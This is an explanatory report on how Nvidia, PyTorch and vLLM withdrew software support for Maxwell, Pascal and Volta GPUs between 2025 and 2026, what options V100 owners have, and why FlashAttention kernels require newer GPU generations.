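# Software support for older GPUs as a limit on their use for AI

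## What does it mean for a GPU to lose software support?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but the same ability suits the arithmetic in neural networks, and large AI models now commonly run on GPUs from the American company Nvidia. To run a model, a GPU needs several layers of software from different organisations, and each organisation decides how long to keep its layer working on older GPUs.

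Since 2025, Nvidia and the maintainers of the main open-source AI projects have been withdrawing software support from GPUs that went on sale in the 2010s. A data-centre GPU from 2017 still multiplies matrices as fast as it did when it was new, but its owner can no longer assume that current AI software will run on it.

### The layers between a GPU and a language model

The lowest layer is firmware, code inside the GPU that starts the chip and manages functions such as power and clock speed. Recent Nvidia chips accept only firmware that the company has cryptographically signed. The next layer is the driver, a program on the host computer that controls the GPU directly. *The CUDA platform*, a chapter of Nvidia's programming guide, compares the driver to an operating system for the GPU, since every use of the card needs it, even showing a picture on a monitor.

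CUDA is Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, and the CUDA Toolkit is the set of compilers and libraries that developers use to write programs for it. Nvidia releases the toolkit separately from the driver. *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, an Nvidia guide for developers, says that the toolkit is for building applications and the driver is for running them. Nvidia can therefore end toolkit support for a card years before it ends driver support.

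Programs that run on the GPU itself are called kernels, and each does one small job, such as adding two lists of numbers. AI developers seldom write their own kernels for ordinary arithmetic. They call Nvidia's libraries, mainly cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for common neural-network operations. PyTorch, the open-source framework in which many researchers write their models, calls these libraries and adds many kernels of its own. The top layer is a serving engine such as vLLM, also open source, which loads a language model and answers many requests efficiently. It adds more kernels, for example to compute attention, the operation that relates each word to the words before it.

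A model runs on a given GPU only if every software layer it uses contains code for that GPU. One missing kernel in the serving engine can stop the model from running even when the driver, the toolkit and PyTorch all support the GPU. Nvidia owns every layer from the firmware up to cuDNN. Anyone may modify PyTorch or vLLM, but their maintainers build the Nvidia versions with Nvidia's compiler, so Nvidia's decisions about which GPUs its toolkit supports tend to affect them too.

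### Architecture generations and compute capability

Nvidia groups its GPUs into architecture generations, which are families of chips that share a design. It also gives each GPU a compute capability, a version number such as 7.0. According to Nvidia's *CUDA GPU Compute Capability* page, this number defines the hardware features and instructions available on the chip. Developers write 7.0 as sm_70 when referring to machine code for that chip. The values below for Turing and later generations come from Nvidia's page, and those for older cards come from *NVIDIA GPU Compute Capability*, a blogger's compilation of Nvidia's lists.

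| Generation | Year | Compute capability | Typical data-centre card | Typical consumer card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | 2014 | 5.0 to 5.3 | M40 (5.2) | GeForce GTX 980 (5.2) |
| Pascal | 2016 | 6.0 to 6.2 | P100 (6.0) | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti (6.1) |
| Volta | 2017 | 7.0 to 7.2 | V100 (7.0) | TITAN V (7.0) |
| Turing | 2018 | 7.5 | T4 (7.5) | GeForce RTX 2080 Ti (7.5) |
| Ampere | 2020 | 8.0 to 8.7 | A100 (8.0) | GeForce RTX 3090 (8.6) |
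| Ada Lovelace | 2022 | 8.9 | L40S (8.9) | GeForce RTX 4090 (8.9) |
| Hopper | 2022 | 9.0 | H100 (9.0) | none |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 10.0 to 12.1 | B200 (10.0) | GeForce RTX 5090 (12.0) |

A GPU's compute capability reflects its features, not its speed. The V100 was Nvidia's flagship for AI training and has far more memory bandwidth than the T4, a small card for running trained models, yet the T4 has the higher compute capability. Software projects usually set their minimum requirement by compute capability. CUDA 13, the current major version of the toolkit, requires at least 7.5, so it supports the T4 but not the V100.

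### Machine code, PTX and the direction of compatibility

GPUs of different generations execute different instructions, so a program needs machine code for the specific design it runs on. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes two stages in producing this code. The compiler first turns the developer's C++ into PTX, an intermediate code for an abstract GPU. An assembler then turns the PTX into machine code for a real GPU.

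A developer can run both stages in advance, which is called offline compilation, and ship finished machine code for a list of named generations. Alternatively, the developer can ship the PTX and leave the last stage to the driver on the user's computer, which translates the code for whatever GPU is installed. One program file can hold machine code for several generations as well as PTX.

Two rules decide which GPUs can use the result. Take a GPU with compute capability X.Y and code built for a.b:

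- ordinary machine code runs if X = a and Y ≥ b;
- PTX runs if X.Y is equal to a.b or higher.

Machine code for 8.6 thus runs on an 8.9 card but not on an 8.0 or 9.0 card, while PTX for 7.0 works on everything from the V100 to Blackwell. Both rules help old programs run on new cards, as in Nvidia's example of a 2018 application that still runs on a Blackwell card in 2025, but neither helps a new program run on an old card.

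Common build practice puts older GPUs at a further disadvantage. According to Nvidia, a typical build for wide compatibility includes machine code for the known targets and PTX for only the newest architecture. That PTX will work on future GPUs but not on older ones, so the owner of an older card depends on the developer having included its generation among the targets.

### One program, three builds, one V100

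Suppose a developer uses different settings to compile three versions of a program that adds two lists of numbers. A user then tries each version on a V100, which has compute capability 7.0, with a driver that supports the card.

The version with sm_70 machine code runs immediately. Nvidia explains in its compatibility guide for Ampere that when a program launches a kernel, CUDA's runtime library checks the GPU's compute capability and picks the best match in the file. Here the match is exact, so the GPU executes the code unchanged.

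The version that contains only sm_80 machine code, for the A100, does not run on a V100. The major version numbers differ, and the file holds no PTX as a fallback, so the launch fails with the message "no kernel image is available for execution on the device". The V100 has the hardware to add two lists, so the fault is in the file. Huawei Cloud's *What Do I Do If cudaCheckError Occurs During Training?*, a help page for customers, recommends setting the build options to compute capability 7.0 for a V100 and compiling again.

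The version with compute_70 PTX and no machine code runs after a delay. The driver translates the PTX into V100 machine code and stores the result, so that later starts are faster until the next driver upgrade empties the store. For a toy program the delay is trivial. For an AI framework it may not be, since Nvidia's Ampere guide warns that translation can extend to every kernel in the linked libraries, including those that the program never launches, and can take a significant amount of time. (Newer versions of CUDA can put off translating a kernel until the program needs it.)

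The lowest compute capability that CUDA 13 can target is 7.5. A V100 can't use sm_75 machine code, because the GPU's minor version number is too low, and it can't use compute_75 PTX either. Everything the CUDA 13 compiler produces therefore fails on a V100 in the same way as the sm_80 version, however simple the program.

### Five events behind the word "support"

News reports tend to use the word "support" for several different things a GPU can lose. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* sounds final, but developers could keep using the 12.x toolkits for these cards. Engadget's *NVIDIA is ending support for its GTX 10-, 9- and 7-series GPUs* reported a plan that included three more years of security updates. The timing can also be unclear, because companies announce a loss before it happens. Deprecation is the notice that support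 will end, and removal is when a given release ends it.

The mildest loss of support is a feature freeze, in which Nvidia declares a GPU generation "feature-complete" and stops adding new CUDA functions for it. Existing software still works after a freeze, and developers can still build new software for the card with the newest toolkit. *Nvidia starts phasing out Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reported this step for those three generations while the current toolkit and gaming driver still supported them.

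Next, Nvidia may remove the generation from the toolkit, as it did for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta in CUDA 13.0 in August 2025. The CUDA 12.9 compiler lists 19 targets, eight of which are below the new minimum compute capability of 7.5. Nvidia's *Release Notes* (2025) for CUDA 13.0 record that cuFFT, which computes Fourier transforms, and cuSPARSE, which handles matrices that are mostly zeros, also dropped the three generations. Existing programs keep running wherever the driver supports the card. Developers can also still build new ones with an older toolkit, and Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2* notes confirm this for the whole 12.x series. Projects that use CUDA 13 but also support the V100 must now maintain two builds.

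Most people who use PyTorch or vLLM don't compile the source code but install a wheel, a prebuilt Python package with machine code for the GPU generations the maintainers chose. Maintainers can drop a generation before Nvidia removes it from the toolkit, or keep it for some time afterwards by building with CUDA 12. Once they drop it, new wheels produce the missing-kernel error on cards of that generation. An owner can then keep using the last wheel that worked, or compile the newer source code for the card with an older toolkit, if the source still compiles with it. Keeping the old wheel is easier, but a language model with a new internal design often needs a newer serving engine than that wheel provides.

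A GPU can also stop receiving driver feature updates. Nvidia's driver branch 580 is the last to support GPUs below compute capability 7.5, and endoflife.date, a community-run tracker, lists August 2026 as the end of its active support. For consumer cards, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms end of Game Ready driver support for Maxwell and Pascal* gives October 2025 as the date of the final regular driver. Nothing on the user's machine stops working at that point. The 580 branch can also run CUDA 13 programs on newer cards in the same computer. The notes for one of its later releases, Nvidia's *Version 580.159.03(Linux)/582.53(Windows)*, list the M40, P100 and V100, as well as Blackwell systems, among the cards that a virtual machine can use directly.

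This arrangement is unlikely to last. CUDA 11 needed driver 450 or later, CUDA 12 needed 525 and CUDA 13 needs 580. If CUDA 14 raises the minimum again, the owner of a mixed machine will have to choose between the new toolkit and the old cards.

Security fixes come last. Branch 580 is a long-term support branch, and Nvidia promises such branches three years of bug fixes and critical security updates on its *Driver Lifecycle* page, though only "on a reasonable effort basis". Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives the end date as June 2028. The tracker lists August 2028, but Nvidia's own date is safer for planning. Consumer cards receive quarterly security updates until October 2028. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases important GeForce Security Update Driver for GeForce GTX 10 Series* describes one of these, version 582.28, which fixes several vulnerabilities and adds no optimisations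 for new games.

The cards still work after the fixes end, but they are more exposed to attack, as Engadget noted. A cloud company that rents GPUs to strangers can hardly run a driver with known security holes, whereas a laboratory with an isolated machine may not care. Eventually an abandoned driver also stops working with new versions of the Linux kernel, and the owner then has to stop upgrading the operating system as well.

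### Soft limits and hard limits

These five events create a soft limit, meaning a restriction that makes a chip slower, more expensive or harder to use, but not impossible to use. A hard limit would be a licence check built into the chip that stops it from working without a valid licence from its vendor. The owner would have to obtain the licence or break the lock, because engineering skill and patience with old software would not be enough to make the chip work.

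How much a soft limit restricts a GPU's owner depends mostly on the owner's skill and patience. A company with its own compiler engineers can rebuild PyTorch for its V100s and keep using them, while a small university group with the same cards may find it cheaper to buy newer ones. A soft limit also takes effect slowly and mainly affects new software and models. Someone who installed a complete set of software in 2024 can use it to run models from 2024 for as long as the card lasts.

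Licence restrictions and the loss of software support also differ in whether they can target particular buyers. A vendor could in principle refuse a licence to one buyer and grant it to another, but when Nvidia removes sm_70 from its compiler, the change affects every V100, whoever owns it.

The line between soft and hard limits is less clear for kernels that rely on instructions the older chip lacks. Recompiling such a kernel will not help, so somebody has to write a different version, which may be slower. The limit is still soft as long as a different version is possible, but writing one can take so much work that few owners would notice the difference.

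The strength of the limit therefore depends on how many GPUs are affected, how much speed is lost, and how much labour and money are needed to keep an older GPU running current models. Losses of support can also differ in intent. Nvidia describes the removal in CUDA 13 as part of its normal support process, in which new designs replace old ones. A vendor, or a government acting through a vendor, might instead withhold software deliberately to restrict chips that other people already have, but it is not obvious that this would stop an owner determined to get around it.

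## When did CUDA, PyTorch and vLLM drop each generation, and why?

Nvidia removed support for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta from its CUDA toolkit in August 2025, and the maintainers of PyTorch and vLLM did the same over much of the following year. vLLM's maintainers stopped supporting the V100 while the PyTorch team was still publishing wheels for it, so for part of 2026 a V100 owner could install the newest PyTorch but not the newest vLLM.

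| Date | Release | Change for older GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 | Nvidia gives notice for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta |
| August 2025 | CUDA 13.0 | Nvidia removes all three from the compiler and libraries |
| August 2025 | Driver branch 580 | Last branch that supports the three generations |
| 2025 | PyTorch 2.8 | Maxwell and Pascal remain only in the CUDA 12.6 build |
| Early 2026 | PyTorch 2.11 | Volta also remains only in the CUDA 12.6 build |
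| By June 2026 | vLLM | Minimum compute capability rises from 7.0 to 7.5 |
| September 2026 | PyTorch 2.14 | The team names it the last release with wheels for the three |
| By late November 2026 | vLLM 0.34.0 | The install page lists only CUDA 13 |
| Mid-2028 | Driver branch 580 | Security fixes end |

### Nvidia's notices and the removal

Nvidia announced the change in the release notes for its last two CUDA 12 versions. In the 12.8 notes, which Tom's Hardware quoted, Nvidia mentioned only the coming feature freeze. In the 12.9 notes, Tom's Hardware reported, Nvidia said it would remove offline compilation and library support in the next major version and advised users to plan a move to newer GPUs. Developers who compiled for the older targets also saw a compiler warning.

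Nvidia removed support for the three generations in CUDA 13.0. The *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025) for that version, dated 7 August, list the change under "Deprecated Architectures", although support had already been removed. Nvidia cut the three generations from the compiler and the libraries at the same time, so developers cannot get around the change by combining an old compiler with new libraries. Anyone building for a V100 has to use the whole toolkit from the 12.x series, and Nvidia recommends 12.9, the last release in that series.

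Driver support for the older cards has lasted longer because their last driver branch, 580, is a long-term support branch. Nvidia released it with CUDA 13.0 and will provide fixes until mid-2028. An ordinary production branch gets only one year of updates, so with one of those the fixes would have stopped in 2026.

Nvidia has since moved to driver branch 620, which the new features in CUDA 13.5 require, according to the *CUDA Toolkit 13.5* release notes. A machine with both a V100 and a newer card must stay on branch 580 to support the V100, so some features are already unavailable on the newer card.

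### PyTorch's dwindling builds

The PyTorch team compiles each release once for each CUDA version it supports and chooses which GPUs each build supports. Users pick a build when they install PyTorch. From version 2.8 on, the team included support for older GPUs in fewer and fewer of these builds.

PyTorch announced in *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update* that the 2.8 builds for CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 would no longer contain code for Maxwell and Pascal, and that Volta would return to the CUDA 12.8 build. The 2.8.0 release notes contradict this by listing Volta among the generations dropped from both builds. The announcement is probably right about CUDA 12.8, because the team later published a separate notice about removing Volta from that build, which would have been unnecessary if Volta were already gone.

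That later notice, PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*, left the builds as follows:

| Build in PyTorch 2.11 | Compute capabilities on the target list |
|---|---|
| CUDA 12.6 | 5.0, 6.0, 7.0, 7.5, 8.0, 8.6, 9.0 |
| CUDA 12.8 | 7.5, 8.0, 8.6, 9.0, 10.0, 12.0 |
| CUDA 13.0 | 7.5, 8.0, 8.6, 9.0, 10.0, 12.0 |

The CUDA 12.6 build also runs on some cards whose compute capability is not on its short list. For example, machine code for 6.0 runs on a GTX 1080 Ti, which has compute capability 6.1. But no build in the table covers both a V100 and a Blackwell card, so a user with one of each needs two installations of PyTorch. CUDA 12.9 can produce code for every generation from Maxwell to Blackwell, so compiler limits did not make this split necessary.

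The PyTorch team removed the CUDA 12.8 build in April 2026 as it prepared version 2.12. According to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*, the CUDA 12.6 build remained as a "legacy" option for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, but only on PyTorch's own download site. PyPI, the public index that Python's installer uses by default, has only the CUDA 13.0 build. A V100 owner who types the usual install command for 2.12 therefore gets a build with no code for the card, and has to know that the CUDA 12.6 build is available from PyTorch's site.

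The legacy build lasted three releases, 2.12 to 2.14. The team was due to remove CUDA 12.6 from its nightly (pre-release) builds on 7 September 2026. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) names 2.14 as the last release with a wheel for Maxwell, Pascal or Volta. By early December there was no sign of 2.15, so 2.14 was apparently still the current version. The 2.14 wheels will remain available for download after 2.15 comes out.

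From 2.15 on, owners of these cards will have to compile PyTorch themselves with a CUDA 12.x toolkit. The team calls this the supported path and will keep one CUDA 12.6 build in its automated tests to catch source code changes that break compilation. The build checks only compilation, so a kernel that compiles but gives wrong results on a V100 could pass, and users would probably have to find the fault themselves. The team has asked them to report any failure they find in the CUDA 12 build. It also asked V100 owners to comment on the plan before it settled the contents of 2.15, because the V100 is the most widely deployed of the affected cards.

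### How the loss reached vLLM

PyTorch dropped Volta from its CUDA 12.8 build because Nvidia had stopped including Volta code in newer binaries of its cuDNN library. In its notice for 2.11, the PyTorch team explained that it could not update cuDNN and keep Volta in the same build. Keeping the V100 would have left everyone who used that build on an old cuDNN, including people with H100s and B200s. The separate CUDA 12.6 build postponed the problem, since it could stay on an older cuDNN without holding anyone else back.

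vLLM depends on PyTorch in turn. Its wheels contain many compiled kernels, and these work only with the CUDA and PyTorch versions against which the maintainers built them. In the release notes for version 0.9.0, vLLM gave it as a rule of thumb that its CUDA policy follows PyTorch's, and the notes for 0.20.0 repeat the rule.

vLLM's *GPU* installation page for version 0.18.1 listed compute capability 7.0 as the minimum and gave the V100 as its first example. By June 2026, the page listed 7.5 as the minimum, and its first example was the T4. The software itself changed in version 0.20.0. According to the release notes, that version moved to PyTorch 2.11 and made CUDA 13.0 the default for vLLM's wheels and container images, and CUDA 13.0 cannot produce code for a V100.

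Users could still choose a CUDA 12.9 build of vLLM for some time afterwards. CUDA 12.9 can compile for the V100, but the June page set the minimum compute capability at 7.5 for those builds too. By 24 November, when 0.34.0 was the current version, vLLM's install page listed compatibility only with CUDA 13.

vLLM dropped the V100 while PyTorch still supported it. The PyTorch team published V100 wheels for every release from 2.11 to 2.14, so vLLM's maintainers could have built a CUDA 12.6 version on top of them. They had done something similar for vLLM 0.9.0, when they offered a CUDA 12.6 wheel on GitHub alongside the default one. In a forum thread, *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a V100 owner reported trying to install vLLM 0.20.0 with the CUDA 12.6 build of PyTorch 2.11, but the installation failed. In practice, vLLM follows PyTorch's default CUDA version, not the legacy build for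 older cards.

Choosing an AMD card over an Nvidia one of similar age did not guarantee longer vLLM support. The MI50, a data-centre GPU from 2018 that AMD's software identifies as gfx906, is a close contemporary of the V100 but lost official support sooner. vLLM 0.18.1 still officially supported the V100, but the list of AMD data-centre cards in its documentation started with the MI200 series, as does the list on the June page.

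### The maintainers' reasons

The PyTorch team made the changes in 2.8 mainly because of the size of its wheels. A wheel contains a separate copy of most GPU kernels for each target, so every additional generation makes the download larger. The CUDA 12.8 build in the table above has six targets. Keeping 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 as well would have brought the total to nine and increased the GPU code by about half, assuming each target takes up a similar amount of space. Everyone who installed that build would have downloaded the extra code, although only owners of old cards could use it.

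File size explains why the team dropped old GPUs from builds that also supported new ones, but not why it ended the CUDA 12.6 build, which was a separate file and made no other wheel larger. The most likely reason for that is the work of maintaining one more build. When the team removed the CUDA 12.8 build in April 2026, it argued that the build added "maintenance burden without clear user benefit", whereas the CUDA 12.6 build still served older GPUs. Five months later the team withdrew the CUDA 12.6 wheels too, and its September notice gives no separate reason for doing so.

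vLLM's testing gives an idea of how large such a burden can be. In an account of its release process, vLLM (2026) describes a test run as 266 jobs spread over dozens of machine types. Most jobs share one container image, which the system builds once at the start of the run. The CUDA toolchain forms the base of this image, the compiled wheels go on top of it, and the test software goes on top of those. To test a second CUDA version properly, the maintainers would have to build the whole stack again and run many of the jobs twice, some of them on V100s that somebody has to provide and keep running. The account does not discuss older GPUs, so it is evidence of the cost and not of the maintainers' motive.

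PyTorch's developers also prefer to follow Nvidia's own policy. In the forum thread *GPU support and obsolescence*, the owner of a Maxwell-generation Titan X asked whether the loss of support reflected real advances in hardware or planned obsolescence. A reply on behalf of the PyTorch releases explained that they keep to the CUDA toolkit's deprecation policy. It also pointed out that the CUDA 12.6 build, which was still available at the time, supported GPUs from about 12 years earlier. The reply recommended old versions of PyTorch for old cards, on the grounds that new versions were unlikely to bring them major improvements. This is a fair point about speed but a weaker one about new models, which may need functions that an old PyTorch lacks. (The Titan X owner did get the speech-recognition program Whisper to work with an older version.)

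Modular, which develops the Mojo programming language and the MAX software for running AI models, also raised its default minimum to Turing. According to its *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*, it needed CUDA 13 for recent bug fixes and optimisations and for new Nvidia hardware, but it added a setting that lets users turn on support for older cards and drivers. Modular has its own compiler for Mojo, which probably made supporting them easier than it would be for a project with many kernels written in CUDA C++.

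The V100's hardware did not force these removals, since PyTorch 2.14 runs on it and the last CUDA 12 toolkit can still build programs for it. Nvidia decided to stop maintaining the code for these GPUs, and the open-source teams then decided that replacing Nvidia's work was not worth their time. Nothing in the notices suggests that anyone wanted to keep particular owners from using their cards.

### A V100 owner in December 2026

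A university group with a server full of V100s on driver branch 580 would have five main options for serving language models to its students in December 2026.

| Option | Work involved | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on vLLM 0.18.1 | One installation | When the group needs a model or fix from a later version |
| Install the CUDA 12.6 wheel of PyTorch 2.14 | One command | When its other software requires PyTorch 2.15 or later |
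| Compile later versions of PyTorch | A new build for each upgrade | When the source code no longer compiles with CUDA 12 |
| Adapt a current version of vLLM | Open-ended programming | Possibly at the next vLLM release |
| Buy GPUs with compute capability 7.5 or higher | A purchase and a migration | When Nvidia drops the new card's generation |

The options that keep the V100s share a further limit, the end of driver fixes in mid-2028.

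Staying on vLLM 0.18.1 is the easiest choice, and it may be enough for a group that is content with its present models. But the group misses more new models and fixes with each release. Version 0.20.0 added support for DeepSeek V4, EXAONE 4.5 and Granite 4.1 Vision, among others, and 0.34.0 added ten more models. Version 0.20.0 also fixed a security flaw that could let an attacker make the server fetch data from addresses the attacker chose. A group that stays on 0.18.1 has to copy such fixes into the old code by hand or shield the server from untrusted users.

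The PyTorch 2.14 wheel suits researchers who write or adapt models directly in PyTorch. They have to specify the version and the CUDA 12.6 download address in the install command, because the default address supplies the CUDA 13 build. The wheel does not solve the group's serving problem, because vLLM's compiled kernels work only with the PyTorch version they were built for, so the group cannot run its vLLM 0.18.1 wheel with PyTorch 2.14. vLLM's documentation explains how to compile the engine against an installed version of PyTorch, but vLLM 0.18.1 predates PyTorch 2.14, so the group might have to fix incompatibilities in the code.

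Compiling PyTorch is more work, though the steps are well documented. The group installs the CUDA 12.6 toolkit, downloads the source code, sets the target list to 7.0 and starts the build. It also needs a cuDNN version from before Nvidia dropped Volta. Companion packages such as torchvision may need compiling too, because their releases are matched to PyTorch versions. The first attempt could easily take a few days. Someone who has done it before can repeat it easily for the next release, but the group then depends on that person staying. The PyTorch team has not promised how long it will keep its CUDA 12.6 compile check.

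A current version of vLLM is the hardest to get working. Its maintainers have dropped the V100 as a target and stopped offering CUDA 12 builds, so the group would have to restore both and then replace any kernel that needs a newer GPU. vLLM's developers also change the code very quickly. Version 0.34.0 alone contains 1,061 commits (individual changes) from 412 contributors, and any one of these changes could break a private V100 version without anyone outside the group noticing. Few university groups could keep up alone, so V100 owners tend to look for a community fork where they can share the work.

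Buying newer cards solves the software problem. Even a T4 from 2018 meets the current minimum hardware requirements of CUDA 13, PyTorch and vLLM. However, it has much less memory bandwidth than a V100 and can't use some vLLM features that require Ampere or later.

For the next year or so, the easiest sensible plan for such a group is probably to keep vLLM 0.18.1 for the models it already serves and install PyTorch 2.14 in a separate environment for experiments. The setup takes an afternoon, and the plan fails only when the group wants to serve a model that vLLM 0.18.1 does not support.

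### Turing is now the oldest supported generation

Now that Volta support has ended, CUDA 13, the newest PyTorch builds and vLLM all require compute capability 7.5 or higher, so Turing is the oldest generation all three support. Tom's Hardware called Turing "next in line" when it reported the notice in CUDA 12.9.

Nvidia has not yet given a comparable notice for Turing in the CUDA 13.5 release notes, where one would expect it. The section on architectures lists no GPU generation as deprecated, and its only entry concerns CUDA 14.0, which will require a newer type of Arm processor in the host computer. Because the section already covers a change planned for the next major version, Turing's absence from it is mildly encouraging for owners of T4s and RTX 2080 Tis. But Nvidia first announced its plan to freeze Volta only two toolkit versions before it removed the generation, so it could still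 give notice for Turing in a later 13.x release and drop it in CUDA 14.0.

Some new parts of CUDA already exclude Turing. CUDA Tile is a recent way of writing kernels in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data and leaves the details to the compiler. According to Nvidia's *CUDA 13.2 Introduces Enhanced CUDA Tile Support and New Python Features*, it works on Ampere, Ada and Blackwell cards, and Nvidia plans to support every generation from Ampere onwards. CUDA Tile kernels will not run on Turing cards such as the T4, even while the rest of the toolkit still supports them. If AI projects adopt CUDA Tile widely, Turing owners could lose access to new software well before Nvidia removes their cards from the compiler.

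## Why do FlashAttention kernels need newer GPUs?

FlashAttention is a family of open-source kernels for computing attention in language models. The first version, from 2022, runs on Turing cards. The second needs Ampere or newer, and the third and fourth target Hopper and Blackwell. The owner of a T4, which is a Turing card, can install current versions of PyTorch and vLLM but can't use any official FlashAttention kernel from version 2 onwards.

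Some FlashAttention kernels use Hopper and Blackwell matrix instructions that earlier chips cannot execute. Version 2 requires Ampere or newer more because of how its developers wrote the code than because of hardware limits, and outside programmers have since written similar kernels for Turing and Volta.

### Why the standard method is slow

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to measure how closely they are related, then mixes the tokens' values in proportion. It does this in several independent heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The length of each list is the head dimension, d, often 64 or 128.

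For a text of N tokens, the queries of one head form a matrix Q with N rows and d columns, and the keys and values form matrices K and V of the same size. Leaving out a scaling factor, the standard method has three steps:

1. Multiply Q by the transpose of K. The result, S, has N rows and N columns and holds a score for every pair of tokens.
2. Apply softmax to each row of S, which means replacing each score s with e^s and dividing by the row's total, so that the row adds up to 1. The result is a matrix of weights, P.
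3. Multiply P by V to get the output O, which has N rows and d columns.

S and P grow much faster than the other matrices as the text gets longer. Doubling its length doubles the size of Q and quadruples the size of S. With 65,536 tokens, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, Q takes up 16 MiB and S takes up 8 GiB for a single head.

The GPU also has to move these matrices to and from main memory. The standard method writes S, reads it back for the softmax, writes P and then reads P again. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that an A100's main memory can deliver 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second, while its on-chip memory delivers about 19. But the on-chip memory holds only 192 KB in each of the card's 108 multiprocessors, the units that execute kernels. Softmax needs little arithmetic for each number it reads, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting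 for data.

Dao and colleagues compared standard attention with FlashAttention on an A100, using a medium-sized GPT-2 model and texts of 1,024 tokens. For a training step, standard attention moved 40.3 GB to and from the GPU's main memory and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention moved 4.4 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds, although it did 13% more arithmetic.

### Computing attention one tile at a time

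FlashAttention avoids writing S and P to main memory at all. It divides Q, K and V into tiles, which are blocks of consecutive rows, and finishes all the work on one tile while the data is on the chip. A thread block, meaning a group of threads that run on one multiprocessor and share its on-chip memory, handles each tile of queries. In version 2 the thread block proceeds as follows:

1. It copies a tile of queries, for example 128 rows, into shared memory, the part of the on-chip memory that programmers control directly.
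2. It copies in a tile of keys and the matching tile of values, for example 64 rows of each.
3. It multiplies the queries by the keys, which gives a 128 × 64 block of scores.
4. It turns the scores into provisional weights, multiplies these by the values and adds the result to a running output.
5. It discards the scores and repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next keys and values.
6. After the last tile, it writes the finished output rows to main memory.

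Softmax makes step 4 difficult, because the correct weight for a token depends on the total of its whole row, and most of the row has not arrived yet. FlashAttention solves this with an older technique called online softmax. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the running sum of exponentials (ℓ) and the running output (o). It starts with m = −∞, ℓ = 0 and o = 0. When a tile arrives with scores s₁, s₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, the kernel updates all three:

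- m′ = max(m, s₁, s₂, …)
- ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)
- o′ = e^(m − m′) · o + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) · vⱼ

Subtracting the maximum score prevents overflow, since e^s quickly becomes too large for the number format as s grows. When a new tile contains a larger score, the kernel rescales the earlier results by e^(m − m′). After the last tile, it divides o by ℓ to get the output for that query.

Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 1 in the first tile and 4 and 3 in the second. After the first tile, the maximum m is 2 and the sum ℓ is 1 + e^(−1), or about 1.368. The second tile raises m to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(−2), which gives 0.185, and adds 1 + e^(−1) for the new scores. The total is 1.553, the same as the standard method would get from all four scores at once. FlashAttention's output therefore differs from the standard method's only through rounding.

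Besides its inputs and output, the kernel needs to store only m and ℓ for each query, and version 2 combines them into one number. For the text of 65,536 tokens, one 32-bit number per query takes 256 KiB, compared with 8 GiB for S. Memory use grows in proportion to N rather than N². In Dao and colleagues' tests on a 40 GB A100, PyTorch's standard attention used 4.4 GB at 2,048 tokens and 17 GB at 4,096, and ran out of memory at 8,192. FlashAttention handled 65,536 tokens on the same card.

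*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that the arithmetic still grows with N², and so does the traffic to main memory. Dao and colleagues proved that this traffic is proportional to N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory. A GPU with less on-chip memory has to use smaller tiles and so gains less. Dao and colleagues saw this on the T4, where the speed-up was smaller than on the A100. But the speed-up was slightly larger on the RTX 3090, where FlashAttention ran 2.5 to 4.5 times as fast as standard attention, compared with two to four times on the A100. The RTX 3090's main memory is slower, so avoiding it saves more time.

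Nothing in the method itself requires a recent GPU. It needs matrix multiplication, exponentials and some on-chip memory, which even Maxwell cards have.

### What each version takes from the hardware

The table lists the Nvidia GPUs that each version officially supports. The speeds are the developers' best results with 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| Version | Year | Supported generations | Hardware features it uses | Best speed |
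|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | Turing, Ampere | Tensor Cores, shared memory | 124 on an A100 |
| 2 | 2023 | Ampere, Ada, Hopper | Asynchronous copies, bfloat16 | 230 on an A100 |
| 3 | 2024 | Hopper | Bulk copies, larger matrix instructions, 8-bit numbers | 740 on an H100 |
| 4 | 2026 | Hopper, Blackwell | Tensor memory, still larger matrix instructions | 1,613 on a B200 |

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices, since Volta. Dao and colleagues built FlashAttention version 1 on an Nvidia kernel that could handle at most 512 tokens. They extended it to longer texts and more types of GPU, including every Turing card available at the time.

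*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the speed of FlashAttention with three changes. The kernel does less arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores, divides a long text among more multiprocessors, and splits the work within each thread block so that threads exchange less data. A Turing card could also carry out these changes, since they concern the algorithm and how the work is divided.

Ampere has two features that help FlashAttention-2. The first is asynchronous copy. On older cards, a thread moving data into shared memory first has to load it into its own registers, the small, fast storage it uses for calculations. According to Nvidia's tuning guide for Ampere, the newer copy instructions avoid these extra registers and work in the background while the threads compute. The second is support for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. It covers the same range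 as 32-bit numbers with fewer significant digits. Nvidia's *Compute Capabilities*, a chapter of its programming guide, lists bfloat16 Tensor Core support only from compute capability 8.0 onwards. Turing's Tensor Cores accept FP16, an older 16-bit format with a much narrower range, and two integer formats.

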